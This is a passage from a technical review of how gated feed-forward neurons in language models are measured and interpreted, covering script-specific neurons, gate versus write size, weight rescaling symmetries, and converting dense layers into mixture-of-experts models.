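In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the languages with the most similar activity were mostly related. French, Spanish and Portuguese formed one group, and Bengali, Hindi and Urdu formed another. English was closer to the first group and Arabic to the second. Liu and colleagues point out that shared alphabets and loanwords might contribute, since English and the Romance languages use the Latin alphabet and Urdu uses a modified Arabic one. A shared alphabet can't explain the whole second group, because Bengali, Hindi and Urdu have three different scripts. But a tokeniser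 trained mostly on English may break all three, and Arabic, into short fragments, which could make their activity similar regardless of ancestry. Tang and colleagues found clearer evidence that script matters. About 25% of the neurons specific to Chinese or Japanese were specific to both, even though the languages are unrelated. They do share many characters.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) transliterated sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, then used LAPE to select language-specific neurons separately for the original and the romanised text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard similarity between the two selections was typically below 0.3. Removing the accents and other diacritics from romanised Hindi again changed most of the selected neurons. The neurons for romanised text also had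 almost no overlap with those for English, so the model doesn't simply process romanised Hindi as if it were English.

Shuffling the words within each sentence while keeping the script had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the similarity between the sets of neurons selected for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Most neurons that LAPE selects seem to respond to particular characters or words, regardless of grammar.

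The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanised text fairly well, so the possibility that small models don't understand romanised text probably doesn't explain why different neurons respond to it. The overlap was somewhat larger in the middle layers, but the average peaked at only about 0.3, in layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B.

Verma and colleagues describe the neurons for the two scripts as nearly disjoint, but some of their results show more overlap than that. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members. The method may also exaggerate how much the neurons differ between scripts. A neuron that opens on Hindi in both scripts could drop out of the LAPE selection for romanised Hindi just because it also opens on other romanised languages. Measuring how often the neurons selected for ordinary Hindi open on romanised Hindi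 would be more direct.

Verma and colleagues trained linear models to predict properties such as language family, syntax and sound system from neuron activations. The models predicted these best when they used neurons selected in both scripts. This suggests that a minority of the neurons reflect linguistic structure, while many reflect the written form.

A neuron that responds to surface features can still be important. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that were still selected after word shuffling, perplexity rose to 2.79 times its normal value on Hindi and 1.12 times on English. Zeroing random neurons gave ratios of 1.06 and 0.95. Zeroing the neurons selected only for text in normal word order gave a ratio of just 1.08 on Hindi. The script experiments therefore change what "Hindi neuron" means, but they don't show that such neurons are dispensable.

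### Neurons that stay active throughout a text

Neurons can also be selective at the level of a single text. In *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) plotted gated products from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with one row per token and one column per neuron. They first rescaled each token's values to remove differences in overall strength. The plots had clear vertical streaks, which means that a neuron that responded relatively strongly to one token tended to do so for the other tokens of the same text. The researchers call this flocking and found it in nearly every layer.

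The most active neurons differed between texts. Dong and colleagues selected the neurons with the highest relative activity for each Wikipedia excerpt, then computed the Jaccard similarity between the selections for every pair of excerpts. In most layers the similarity was low unless the selections were large, and large selections overlap even by chance. The expected similarity between random sets is about 0.05 if each contains 10% of the neurons, 0.33 at 50% and 0.82 at 90%. Kabakibo and colleagues found their core of neurons shared by all tasks using selections of 40%, so the two findings are compatible, because a broad set of moderately active neurons can be common to most texts while the few strongest ones change.

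To test whether these differences matter, Dong and colleagues used all of each model's neurons to process a news article, but only half of them to generate the summary. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary.

| Neurons used for writing | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Half, chosen for each article | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Half, the same for the whole dataset | 23.3 | 22.5 |

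Choosing neurons separately for each article worked better in both models, even though all the articles came from the same dataset and were used for the same task. Which neurons are useful therefore varies between articles, even within a single task.

Flocking doesn't seem to depend on the tokens of a text sharing a topic. Dong and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a text, and also tried tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the streaks still appeared in Gemma 7B. They thought the streaks might be even more consistent than in normal text, and suggest that something in real language makes activity more varied. They published this comparison for only one layer and judged it by eye. But a random sequence has no topic or grammar, so steady activity throughout a text isn't evidence that a neuron represents the text's meaning.

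The constant part of the input could produce streaks in random text, but it would produce the same streaks in every sequence. The researchers don't report whether two random sequences have the same strongest neurons. If they do, the constant is a good explanation. Otherwise, something specific to each sequence must reach most of its tokens, probably through attention.

### Controls for wording, baseline and training

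Four controls would help to separate a preference for a task from its simpler explanations.

| Control | If neurons respond to the task itself | If the simpler explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Give all tasks the same template and length | Related tasks still form blocks | The blocks fade |
| Shuffle the words | Selectivity weakens | Selectivity remains |
| Add new datasets with different wording | The same neurons respond to the same skills | Other neurons respond |
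| Use an untrained copy of the model | The patterns disappear | The patterns remain |

Han and colleagues came closest to controlling for templates. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item was a pair of almost identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activation differed between the two prompts by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron. A neuron that responds only to the template or length has the same activation on both prompts, so it scores close to zero.

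They then compared the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores on each task. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.05%. Related tasks therefore depend on some of the same neurons for reasons other than a shared template. But Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on the answer, not its average activity. A neuron could be crucial for arithmetic even if its gate is open on every task, so the result supports a division of labour but doesn't show that it can be seen in gate values.

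Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. For example, questions about social situations mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues report that the overlap in neurons carries information about the domains beyond what the prompts' similarity in meaning explains. When they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, it separated language tasks from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, on which GPT-2 answered no better than chance. They argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of these words, so vocabulary alone can't produce the finer divisions. But the scores depend on how a neuron affects the correct answer, so they may be mostly noise for a model that can't solve the task, which weakens the argument.

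Shuffling has been informative for languages and single texts and would be easy to try on the Flan-v2 tasks, but Zhao and colleagues did not do so. If the blocks looked the same after the words in every prompt were shuffled, vocabulary would be their likely cause.

The evidence on new tasks is also thin. Zhao and colleagues tested their converted models on five benchmarks, but four of these (HellaSwag, PIQA and the two parts of ARC) are also in their list of calibration tasks, which leaves only MMLU as a new task. When they replaced the Flan-v2 samples with ordinary web text from C4, the average score on the four benchmarks fell from 68.4 to 66.9, but the MMLU score hardly changed, from 61.6 to 61.2. Choosing varied calibration tasks therefore brought almost no advantage on MMLU. A better test would select neurons on some datasets in a cluster and check whether those neurons also respond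 to a new dataset that requires the same skill in different words. Liang and colleagues used paired datasets that resemble this, but they compared the inputs to the layers instead of the neurons.

Tuomi compared several trained models with copies with random weights, and the results suggest that an untrained network would also have a universal core. In the untrained copy of Phi-2, the average vector was 54–78% as long as a typical one, a larger proportion than in the trained model. It also pointed in almost exactly the same direction for prose, code and random tokens. The constant term was positive for about half of the neurons and negative for the rest. Many neurons in an untrained network should therefore have nearly the same average activation on every kind of text, some with mostly open gates.

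An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B would thus be a useful baseline for the CV. The blocks of related tasks are less likely to appear in it, since its average input hardly differs even between prose and code. They could still appear, because random weights turn different words into different vectors. Tasks with a common vocabulary would therefore have slightly more similar inputs, and normalising the activations could make such small differences visible.

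## What the gate value leaves out

A neuron whose gate opens mainly on translation tasks may still do almost nothing for translation, even if controls for wording and length have ruled out simpler explanations. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is the product of its gate value, its up value and its down vector, so the gate value alone doesn't determine how much the neuron adds or in which direction.

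### How much a neuron adds

Researchers often call the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream its write. The size of the write is

write size = |Swish(g · x) (u · x)| ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of the down vector. A neuron with a gate value of 1.0, an up value of 0.1 and a down vector of length 0.5 has a write size of 0.05. Another neuron might have a gate value of only 0.2, but an up value of 3 and a down vector of length 1. Its write size is 0.6, twelve times as large, even though its gate is much less open.

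The up value can also make a neuron specialised when its gate is not. Suppose the gate value is 1 on all 48 tasks, while the up value is 3 on one task and 0.1 on the others. The CV of the gate values is zero, so the neuron counts as consistent, but the CV of its write sizes is 2.6, far above the cut-off of 0.6.

Recording the average up value next to the average gate value doesn't solve the problem, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Take a neuron whose gate value is 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, and whose up value is 3 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The averages are 1 and 1.5, which multiply to 1.5. But if both values are high on the same tokens, the gated product averages 3, and if they are high on different tokens, it is always zero. The general rule is

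average of a·b = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance depends on how the gate and up values vary together from token to token, which can't be recovered from their separate averages. Opposite signs can also cancel. If the gate value is always 1 and the up value alternates between 3 and −3, the gated product averages zero even though the neuron makes a large write on every token. Measuring how much a neuron adds therefore requires computing the write size for each token before averaging.

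### The arbitrary scale of the up vector

Multiply a neuron's up vector by any nonzero number c and divide its down vector by c. The two changes cancel:

Swish(g · x) (cu · x) (d / c) = Swish(g · x) (u · x) d

The layer's output and every gate value stay the same for every input, but the gated product is now c times as large. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this identity in matrix form, with a separate c for each neuron.

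Multiplying a neuron's up vector by 100 and dividing its down vector by 100 could move the neuron from the bottom of a ranking by gated product to the top without changing the function the model computes. Real models are probably less extreme because weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the weights, favours up and down vectors of similar length, but two neurons can still differ in scale. Write size is the absolute gated product times the length of the down vector, so it stays the same under this rescaling. One can also rescale every neuron so that its down vector has length 1, which makes the absolute gated product equal to the write size.

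The arbitrary scale affects how to read the vertical streaks that Dong and colleagues found in their plots of gated products. A neuron with a long up vector and a short down vector could produce a streak in every text, including random tokens, even if its writes were no larger than its neighbours'. But a neuron's scale is the same in every text, so scale can't explain why the strongest neurons differed from one Wikipedia excerpt to the next.

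Gradient size is also an unreliable measure of a neuron's importance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling the up and down vectors without changing the model's function multiplies their gradients by reciprocal factors, so a ranking of neurons by the size of either gradient can change.

Gate values have the advantage of staying the same when a neuron's up vector is multiplied by a constant c and its down vector is divided by c, so the CV, activation rate, LAPE and overlap coefficient stay the same too. But this is only because gate values don't depend on the up and down vectors, which also means they cannot measure how much a neuron contributes to the layer's output. Multiplying the down vector by 10 while leaving the up vector alone makes the neuron add ten times as much to the output, and setting the down vector to zero makes it add nothing. The neuron's gate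 values on the same inputs are identical in both cases.

Whether the gate vector can also be rescaled depends on the activation function. For positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so in a ReGLU layer one can double the gate vector, halve the down vector and get the same output. The sizes of two neurons' gate values are then not comparable, although their activation rates and CVs still are. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that SwiGLU lacks this symmetry because Swish(cz) is generally not c Swish(z). For example, doubling a gate input from 1 to 2 raises the gate value from 0.73 to 1.76, and doubling it from −1 to −2 changes the gate value from −0.27 to −0.24. Dividing the rescaled function by c gives

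Swish(cz) / c = z / (1 + e^(−cz))

This is almost ReLU when c is very large, and almost z/2 when c is close to zero, which is a straight line that barely works as a gate. The length of a SwiGLU gate vector therefore affects what the neuron computes, and rescaling the up and down vectors cannot undo the effect of changing that length.

Flipping the signs of both the up and down vectors leaves a neuron's output unchanged, so a positive gated product has no meaning until one knows which way the down vector points. For one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) list 5.12 as the highest gated product and −3.48 as the lowest. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting gated neurons, gives the same neuron's extremes as 3.48 and −5.12. The down vector corresponds to "minus again" in the earlier paper and to "again" in the later one, so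 the two papers evidently use opposite signs for the same function.

### Strengthening or weakening a direction

Although the signs of the up and down vectors are arbitrary on their own, the angle between the two vectors is not. Ignoring the normalisation step, one can ask how much a neuron changes the residual stream along its own up vector. Taking the dot product of u with the neuron's write gives

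Swish(g · x) (u · x) (u · d)

Suppose the gate is open. If u · d is positive, the neuron's change to x along u has the same sign as u · x, so the neuron strengthens whatever is already present in that direction. If u · d is negative, the neuron weakens it. Flipping the signs of both vectors, or multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c, leaves u · d unchanged.

Gerstner and Schütze use this idea to sort neurons into six classes from their weights alone. They compute the cosines between a neuron's vectors and treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the gate and down vectors they use the absolute cosine, since its sign depends on the arbitrary sign of the down vector.

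| Up and down vectors | Gate vector along the line of the down vector | Gate vector roughly perpendicular to the down vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "review" when the residual stream already points to "review", for instance after the description of an e-book. In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate adds a separate condition. For example, the up and down vectors might both correspond to "review", while the gate opens if a verb is likely next. The OLMo neuron for "when" is a proportional change neuron. Its gate and down vectors lie roughly along one line, and the up value sets how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts.

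Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, the median cosine between the up and down vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. About a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B fell outside the orthogonal output class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Full depletion neurons are much rarer. OLMo-7B has only about 850 among its 352,256 neurons, so although its late layers tend towards depletion, few of their neurons are full depletion neurons.

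The alignment is much stronger than chance would produce, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size OLMo-7B uses, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. At a cosine of 0.5, though, three quarters of the down vector's squared length still lies in other directions. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the input contains "Ireland", and that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it by removing neurons. Their detailed examples also come from the last few layers and from neurons they expected to be easy to interpret.

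### Two conditions for one concept

Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and up vectors both correspond to the same concept, which they call double checking. This is possible even though most gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular, because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1).

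A neuron can respond more precisely when its gate and up vectors set two different conditions. If both vectors were (1, 0), the gated product would be strongly positive for any input with a large first coordinate. If the gate vector were (1, 0) and the up vector (0, 1), both coordinates would have to be large. One OLMo neuron that promotes "well" works roughly like this, and its strongest response was to "Oh" in a text that continued with "well".

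In such a neuron, the gate value is only half of the test. It can be high on many texts where the up value is small, and the neuron then adds very little. The up value can also have the opposite sign. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose three vectors all relate to cities and which activates on "Paris". Based on its weights, they suggest that when the gate value is high but the up value doesn't indicate a city, the neuron promotes related alternatives, such as the French government. They call most such additional cases quick analyses, so the details may be wrong. But the arithmetic allows this behaviour, and a gate profile would record activity on "Paris" whether or not the up value indicated a city.

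### Identical gates, opposite effects

Two neurons can have the same gate and up vectors but opposite down vectors, d and −d. Their gate values are equal on every token, so they get the same result on every score in use. If d points along u, one neuron strengthens the direction of u and the other weakens it by the same amount. If both were in the same layer, their outputs would cancel, and the layer would compute the same function without them.

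Neurons whose gates open on legal text could include some that promote legal terms and some that suppress them. It would be reasonable to call them all legal specialists if the term referred only to when they are active, but it would be misleading as a description of what they do.

Gate statistics are partly related to direction. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine of a neuron's up and down vectors and how often its gate value is above zero, so neurons that weaken what is present tend to have gates that open more often. If the same holds in Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons that are active on every task may include unusually many weakening neurons, which would fit poorly with the idea that the shared core mainly supplies general knowledge. One could check this from the weights alone.

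### Small negative gate values

A slightly negative gate value flips the sign of the neuron's output, so a strengthening neuron slightly weakens the direction and a weakening neuron slightly strengthens it.

The OLMo neuron for "again" depends on this reversal. Its up and down vectors have a cosine of −0.85, so it is a depletion neuron when the gate is open. *GLUScope* sorts a neuron's activity by the signs of the gate and up values. The gate is open and the up value is negative on 67.7% of tokens, and the strongest responses of this kind come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". Both values are negative on another 17.3% of tokens. The strongest of these responses occur where "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once", and there the neuron makes "again" more likely. The gated product never exceeds 1.58 when both values are negative, so a list of the neuron's largest positive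 and negative responses would not show this role. An activation rate would count the same tokens as inactive.

Kong and colleagues' experiment on negative gate inputs and grammar used the neurons whose gate inputs deviate most from a bell curve. Zeroing the negative inputs of 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Closed gates also have a large combined effect across whole layers. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) studied ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters. Between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a typical token, and between 53% and 91% of neurons in the layers examined were strengthening neurons. Each strengthening neuron subtracts a small amount of the direction it responds to when its gate is closed. Together with the other neurons in the layer, they subtract 15% to 46% of an average direction in the layer's input.

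To test whether negative gate values cause the cancellation between layers, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of Swish to zero. At the start, the feed-forward layers they measured each cancelled an average of about 34% of what the previous layer had added. By the end, this had fallen to about zero, compared with 32% in a copy that kept the normal function. The model without negative gate values also predicted text somewhat worse, with a loss of 2.89 instead of 2.72.

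This combined effect is mostly unselective. The layers damped the previous layer's write about as much as other directions, including writes from different tokens. So closed gates substantially influence the layer's output, but that doesn't make each closed neuron a specialist. The neurons Kong and colleagues studied may be a selective minority within a much more uniform background.

### How often a gate opens and how much comes out

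An activation rate gives every open gate the same weight, whatever the neuron adds. Ge and colleagues provide a clear example of how misleading this can be. Their gate that falls back to zero for large inputs, called MemGLU, has the form

c₀ tanh(z) / cosh(z)

where c₀ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The function peaks at a gate input of 0.88. The researchers took its shape from a model of the memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In MemGLU and SwiGLU models, they measured how often gate inputs were above 0.88, and how much of the total squared size of the gate values and gated products came from those inputs.

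| Model | Gate inputs above 0.88 | Share of squared gate values | Share of squared gated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, 9M parameters | 2.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| MemGLU, 9M parameters | 5.2% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| SwiGLU, 30M parameters | 5.0% | 50.9% | 54.9% |
| MemGLU, 30M parameters | 4.0% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

In the smaller models, MemGLU gates had high inputs almost twice as often as SwiGLU gates, but the share of the squared products that came from those inputs was only a quarter as large. This is partly because MemGLU's gate function gives small values for very large inputs. Judging only by how often gate inputs were high, a reader would wrongly conclude that the MemGLU model relies on them more. Comparing the models' losses would not have revealed the difference either, because they were nearly equal.

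The SwiGLU rows also show why up values need to be recorded. In the 9M model, high gate inputs account for 49% of squared gated products but 34% of squared gate values. These shares would be equal if the size of the up values were unrelated to how far the gates open, so up values tend to be larger where gates are wide open. The difference between the shares is much smaller in the 30M model.

To get these figures, Ge and colleagues add up squared gated products over all neurons but leave out the lengths of the down vectors. Rescaling the up and down vectors of a few neurons could therefore change the last column without changing either model's predictions. Using squared write sizes would fix this problem.

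### What to record with a gate profile

A few additional measurements would show most of what a gate profile leaves out.

| Measurement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Average write size on each task | How much the neuron adds when it is active |
| Share of tokens with each combination of gate and up signs | How often the neuron adds its down vector, subtracts it, or acts through a closed gate |
| Cosine between the up and down vectors | Whether an open gate strengthens or weakens a direction |
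| Contribution along the layer's output | How much of the write remains after the neurons' writes are summed |

For the contribution along the output, let y be the layer's total output. Each neuron contributes

Swish(g · x) (u · x) (d · y) / ‖y‖

and these contributions add up exactly to ‖y‖, the length of the output. Two neurons that cancel each other may both have large write sizes, but their contributions along y add up to zero. Like write size, this measure doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale or sign of the up vector. It still covers only one layer. A large contribution to a layer's output need not affect the model's answer, and measuring that requires an intervention.

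A gate value alone also can't show why the gate opened. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate vector of one Gemma 2 2B neuron into several parts, including ones that correspond to markers of time, negation and programming terms for graphical interfaces. It tests the parts on 40 sentences that match each description and 40 neutral ones, all written by another language model. In the examples shown, the matching sentences produced higher peak activations. The same gate value could therefore come from a date, a negation or a piece of code, while the neuron always writes along the same line. Keeping the texts with the strongest responses separately for each combination of signs makes such mixtures easier to notice.

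These additions take little compute. Gerstner and Schütze report that computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model. Collecting the sign combinations, averages and example texts for every neuron in OLMo-7B took about five days on a single GPU for 20 million tokens. A calibration set of a few hundred samples is far smaller, and the model already computes every up value and gated product when it processes the text.

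## Grouping neurons into experts as a test of the reading

If neurons with similar activation profiles work together, it should be possible to split a dense layer into groups of such neurons and run only some groups for each token with little loss in performance. Researchers have converted dense models into mixtures of experts since 2021, mainly to save computation. These conversions also test whether activation profiles identify neurons that work together, because a converted model does better when neurons that matter for the same tokens are in the same group. But its score also depends on the router, which neurons always run, and any later training, so a good score can have several causes.

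### From ReLU models to gated ones

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) split the feed-forward layers of trained Transformers into groups of neurons and built routers to choose groups for each input. The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance on various tasks while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters. The method relied on ReLU, whose exact zeros let a model skip inactive neurons without error. Grouping neurons by the similarity of their input weights worked better than grouping neurons that were active together.

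*Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) returned to activity patterns for gated models. Its method, which other papers call CMoE, marks the ten neurons in a layer with the largest absolute gated products for each token. The neurons marked most often form the shared expert. The method then clusters the remaining neurons into routed experts of equal size, based on which tokens they were marked for. In the main setup, three of each layer's eight blocks are shared and the router picks three of the other five, so 75% of the neurons run.

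The calibration set was eight WikiText passages of 2,048 tokens each. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so the average neuron gets only about 15 marks, which is little information for grouping neurons. The marks come from gated products, so they also depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's up vector.

Pei and colleagues argue that neurons fall into two natural groups, a small one that is active on nearly every token and a large one that is rarely active. In their histogram for Llama 2 7B, which marks the top 1,000 neurons instead of the top ten, a few neurons have activation rates close to 100%, but three quarters have rates below 9.5%. A shared expert with three of the eight blocks contains 37.5% of the neurons, so at least a third of its neurons must have rates below 9.5%. Most of the "always active" expert may therefore be neurons that are rarely among the strongest.

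However, the selection of shared neurons is fairly stable across domains. When Pei and colleagues chose them separately on mathematics, science and code, any two selections overlapped by 80% to 86%. If each selection were a random 37.5% of the neurons, the expected overlap would be only 37.5%. This is stronger evidence of a common core than a heat map, although the constant part of the layer's input could produce the same overlap.

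The converted model got worse as more blocks were skipped. With 16 blocks per layer, its perplexity on WikiText was 5.78 with a quarter of the neurons skipped, 7.71 with half and 12.73 with three quarters. The dense model's perplexity was 5.27. These figures probably understate the damage, because Pei and colleagues fine-tuned the converted model on WikiText but did not fine-tune the dense one. The fine-tuning could also explain why the converted model slightly outperformed the dense model, with a perplexity of 5.25, when it skipped only an eighth of its neurons.

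### How ExpertWeaver builds its experts

ExpertWeaver, which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, starts from activation profiles, the lists of each neuron's average gate values on the calibration samples. It splits each layer into 64 blocks of equal size, or 224 neurons per block in Llama 3 8B. If r is the share of neurons in a layer with a CV above 0.6, the shared expert gets a fraction

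α = 0.7 − 0.5r

of the layer's neurons, rounded to whole blocks. At 25% sparsity, 48 of the 64 blocks run for each token, which gives these configurations:

| Specialised neurons in the layer | Shared blocks | Routed blocks that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 3 of 19 |
| Half | 29 | 19 of 35 |
| All | 13 | 35 of 51 |

The same number of neurons runs in every case, and the CV affects only how many of them the router can choose. In a layer without specialised neurons, 45 of the 48 blocks that run are the same for every token, so converting the layer is close to deleting some of its neurons.

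The shared expert takes the neurons with the highest average activation, not the lowest CV, so it can favour selective neurons over steady ones. Suppose one neuron has an average gate value of 0.1 on every task, while another averages 3 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest. The steady neuron has a CV of zero and the selective one has a CV of 1, but the selective neuron's overall average is 15 times as high, so it is much more likely to be placed in the shared expert. Choosing neurons by average activation limits errors, since leaving out strong neurons does more damage, but it doesn't test whether every task needs the low-CV neurons.

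Balanced k-means then sorts the remaining neurons into routed experts. It starts with randomly chosen profiles as centres. It then assigns each neuron to the nearest centre that still has room and moves each centre to the average of its neurons' profiles, repeating these two steps until the groups settle. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between the profiles and their centres.

That distance depends on how strongly a neuron activates as well as on which tasks. For example, two neurons with average gate values of (2, 0) and (0.2, 0) on two tasks respond to the same task, but their profiles are 1.8 apart. A third neuron with values of (0, 0.2) responds to the other task, yet its profile is only 0.28 from the second neuron's. The algorithm, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, doesn't rescale the profiles, so it would tend to group weak neurons together regardless of which tasks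 they respond to. Dividing each profile by its length would avoid this.

Averaging over whole samples causes another mismatch. If one neuron opens on numbers and another on verbs, they can have nearly identical profiles on texts that contain both, even though they are never active on the same token. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so grouping these two neurons into one expert brings no benefit. CMoE avoids this by comparing activity token by token.

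Finally, ExpertWeaver needs a router. It averages the gate vectors of the n neurons in each routed expert and takes the dot product of the result with the layer's input:

score = ((1/n) Σ g_j) · x = (1/n) Σ (g_j · x)

The score is therefore the average gate input of the expert's neurons before Swish. The model runs the routed experts with the highest scores and adds their unweighted outputs to that of the shared expert. This requires no training, but an expert can get a low score even when a few of its gates are wide open. For example, an expert with four neurons and gate inputs of 8, −4, −4 and −4 gets a score of −1, while one with four inputs of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5. The router ranks the second expert higher, although the total magnitude of its gate values after Swish is only 1.2, compared with 8.2 for the first. The score also leaves out the up and down vectors.

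### Single gates compared with fixed groups

Choosing neurons individually preserves far more of the model's performance than choosing fixed groups. The table gives average scores on the same five benchmarks. LLM-Pruner and FLAP are older methods that permanently remove parts of the model. None of the results involve training after conversion.

| Method | Share skipped or removed | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
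|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0% | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Strongest gates for each token | 50% | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| ExpertWeaver | 25% | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| CMoE | 25% | 57.2 | not tested |
| LLM-Pruner | 25% | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FLAP | 25% | 45.8 | 58.7 |

Silencing half of the neurons individually lowers Llama 3 8B's average score by 4.6 points, while skipping a quarter of them in ExpertWeaver's groups lowers it by 12.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drops are 2.3 and 8.2 points. Random guessing would score about 30 on average, so the Llama model loses almost 30% of its advantage over guessing when ExpertWeaver skips a quarter of its neurons.

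Zhao and colleagues attribute ExpertWeaver's lead over LLM-Pruner and FLAP to keeping all the neurons available and choosing among them for each input. The lead is large on Llama 3 8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B ExpertWeaver is only two points ahead of LLM-Pruner. The two methods score within a point of each other on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy with that model, and nearly all of the difference comes from MMLU (61.6 for ExpertWeaver, 55.9 for LLM-Pruner) and ARC-Challenge. Choosing experts for each token therefore seems to help little with some abilities.

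A likely reason for the gap between single gates and groups is that the neurons each token needs are spread over so many groups that running all of those groups would mean running most of the layer. If so, the profiles capture broad tendencies in when neurons are active, but much of the selection varies from token to token and does not follow the groups.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the groups, however. The method that selects single neurons computes every gate value and then keeps the largest, whereas ExpertWeaver's router has to predict which groups matter from one averaged vector per group. Some of the 12.4 points may therefore come from bad predictions. One could measure how many by computing all the gate values, running the groups with the largest total, and seeing how much the score recovers. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test, which would save no computation but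 would separate the quality of the groups from that of the router.

### Learned groups and routers

Experiments with learned groups suggest that both the method and the use of fixed groups contribute to the loss. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of a dense model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent to learn which neurons belong together and how to route tokens to them. Its training objective rewards the converted model for matching the dense model's predictions and predicting the next token. The groups and router can adapt to each other, whereas CMoE and ExpertWeaver fix the groups first and then derive a router from them. *ToMoE* also finds experts and trains a router in a single stage without changing the model's weights.

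Bamba and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B on three of the same benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of their results. Their scores for the dense model differ by at most 1.4 points. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' dense scores.

| Method | Neurons skipped | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0% | 80.3 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Strongest gates for each token | 50% | 78.6 | 59.7 | 78.9 |
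| DOT-MoE | 50% | 67.9 | 50.3 | 74.2 |
| CMoE | 50% | 42.7 | 28.4 | 62.8 |
| ExpertWeaver | 25% | 72.3 | 53.5 | 76.3 |

DOT-MoE scores 25 points higher than CMoE on HellaSwag when half of the neurons are skipped. Neither method had changed the weights at this stage, so the dense model must contain much better groups, or allow much better routing, than CMoE finds. A low score for CMoE is therefore weak evidence that working groups don't exist. But even DOT-MoE's learned groups score about 11 points lower than individually chosen neurons, so using fixed groups does seem to lower the score substantially, at least with groups of 128 neurons and a simple linear router.

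CMoE's router may cause much of its losses. It scores each expert by the gated product of one representative neuron. The published formula keeps the product's sign, so a large negative value puts the expert at the bottom of the ranking, even though it is as strong a response as a large positive one. Strong gated products are negative about as often as positive, so unless the code takes absolute values, the router would often skip an expert just when its representative neuron responds most strongly. CMoE also performed poorly with more, smaller experts. When Bamba and colleagues split each layer of Qwen2.5-7B into 37 experts and ran nine, perplexity on WikiText exceeded 5,000.

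DOT-MoE's better scores show that some division of neurons into groups works moderately well, but not that gate profiles identify the right groups, because DOT-MoE's training never used those profiles. A strong test of the profiles would be whether neurons in the same group learned by DOT-MoE have more similar profiles than neurons in different groups. If they do, two very different methods give similar results about which neurons work together.

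### Layer sizes and calibration texts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether varying the size of the shared expert between layers helps. They tried many pairs of minimum and maximum sizes, including equal pairs, which gave every layer the same configuration. These uniform configurations scored lower on MMLU, and the best result came from a minimum of 20% and a maximum of 70%.

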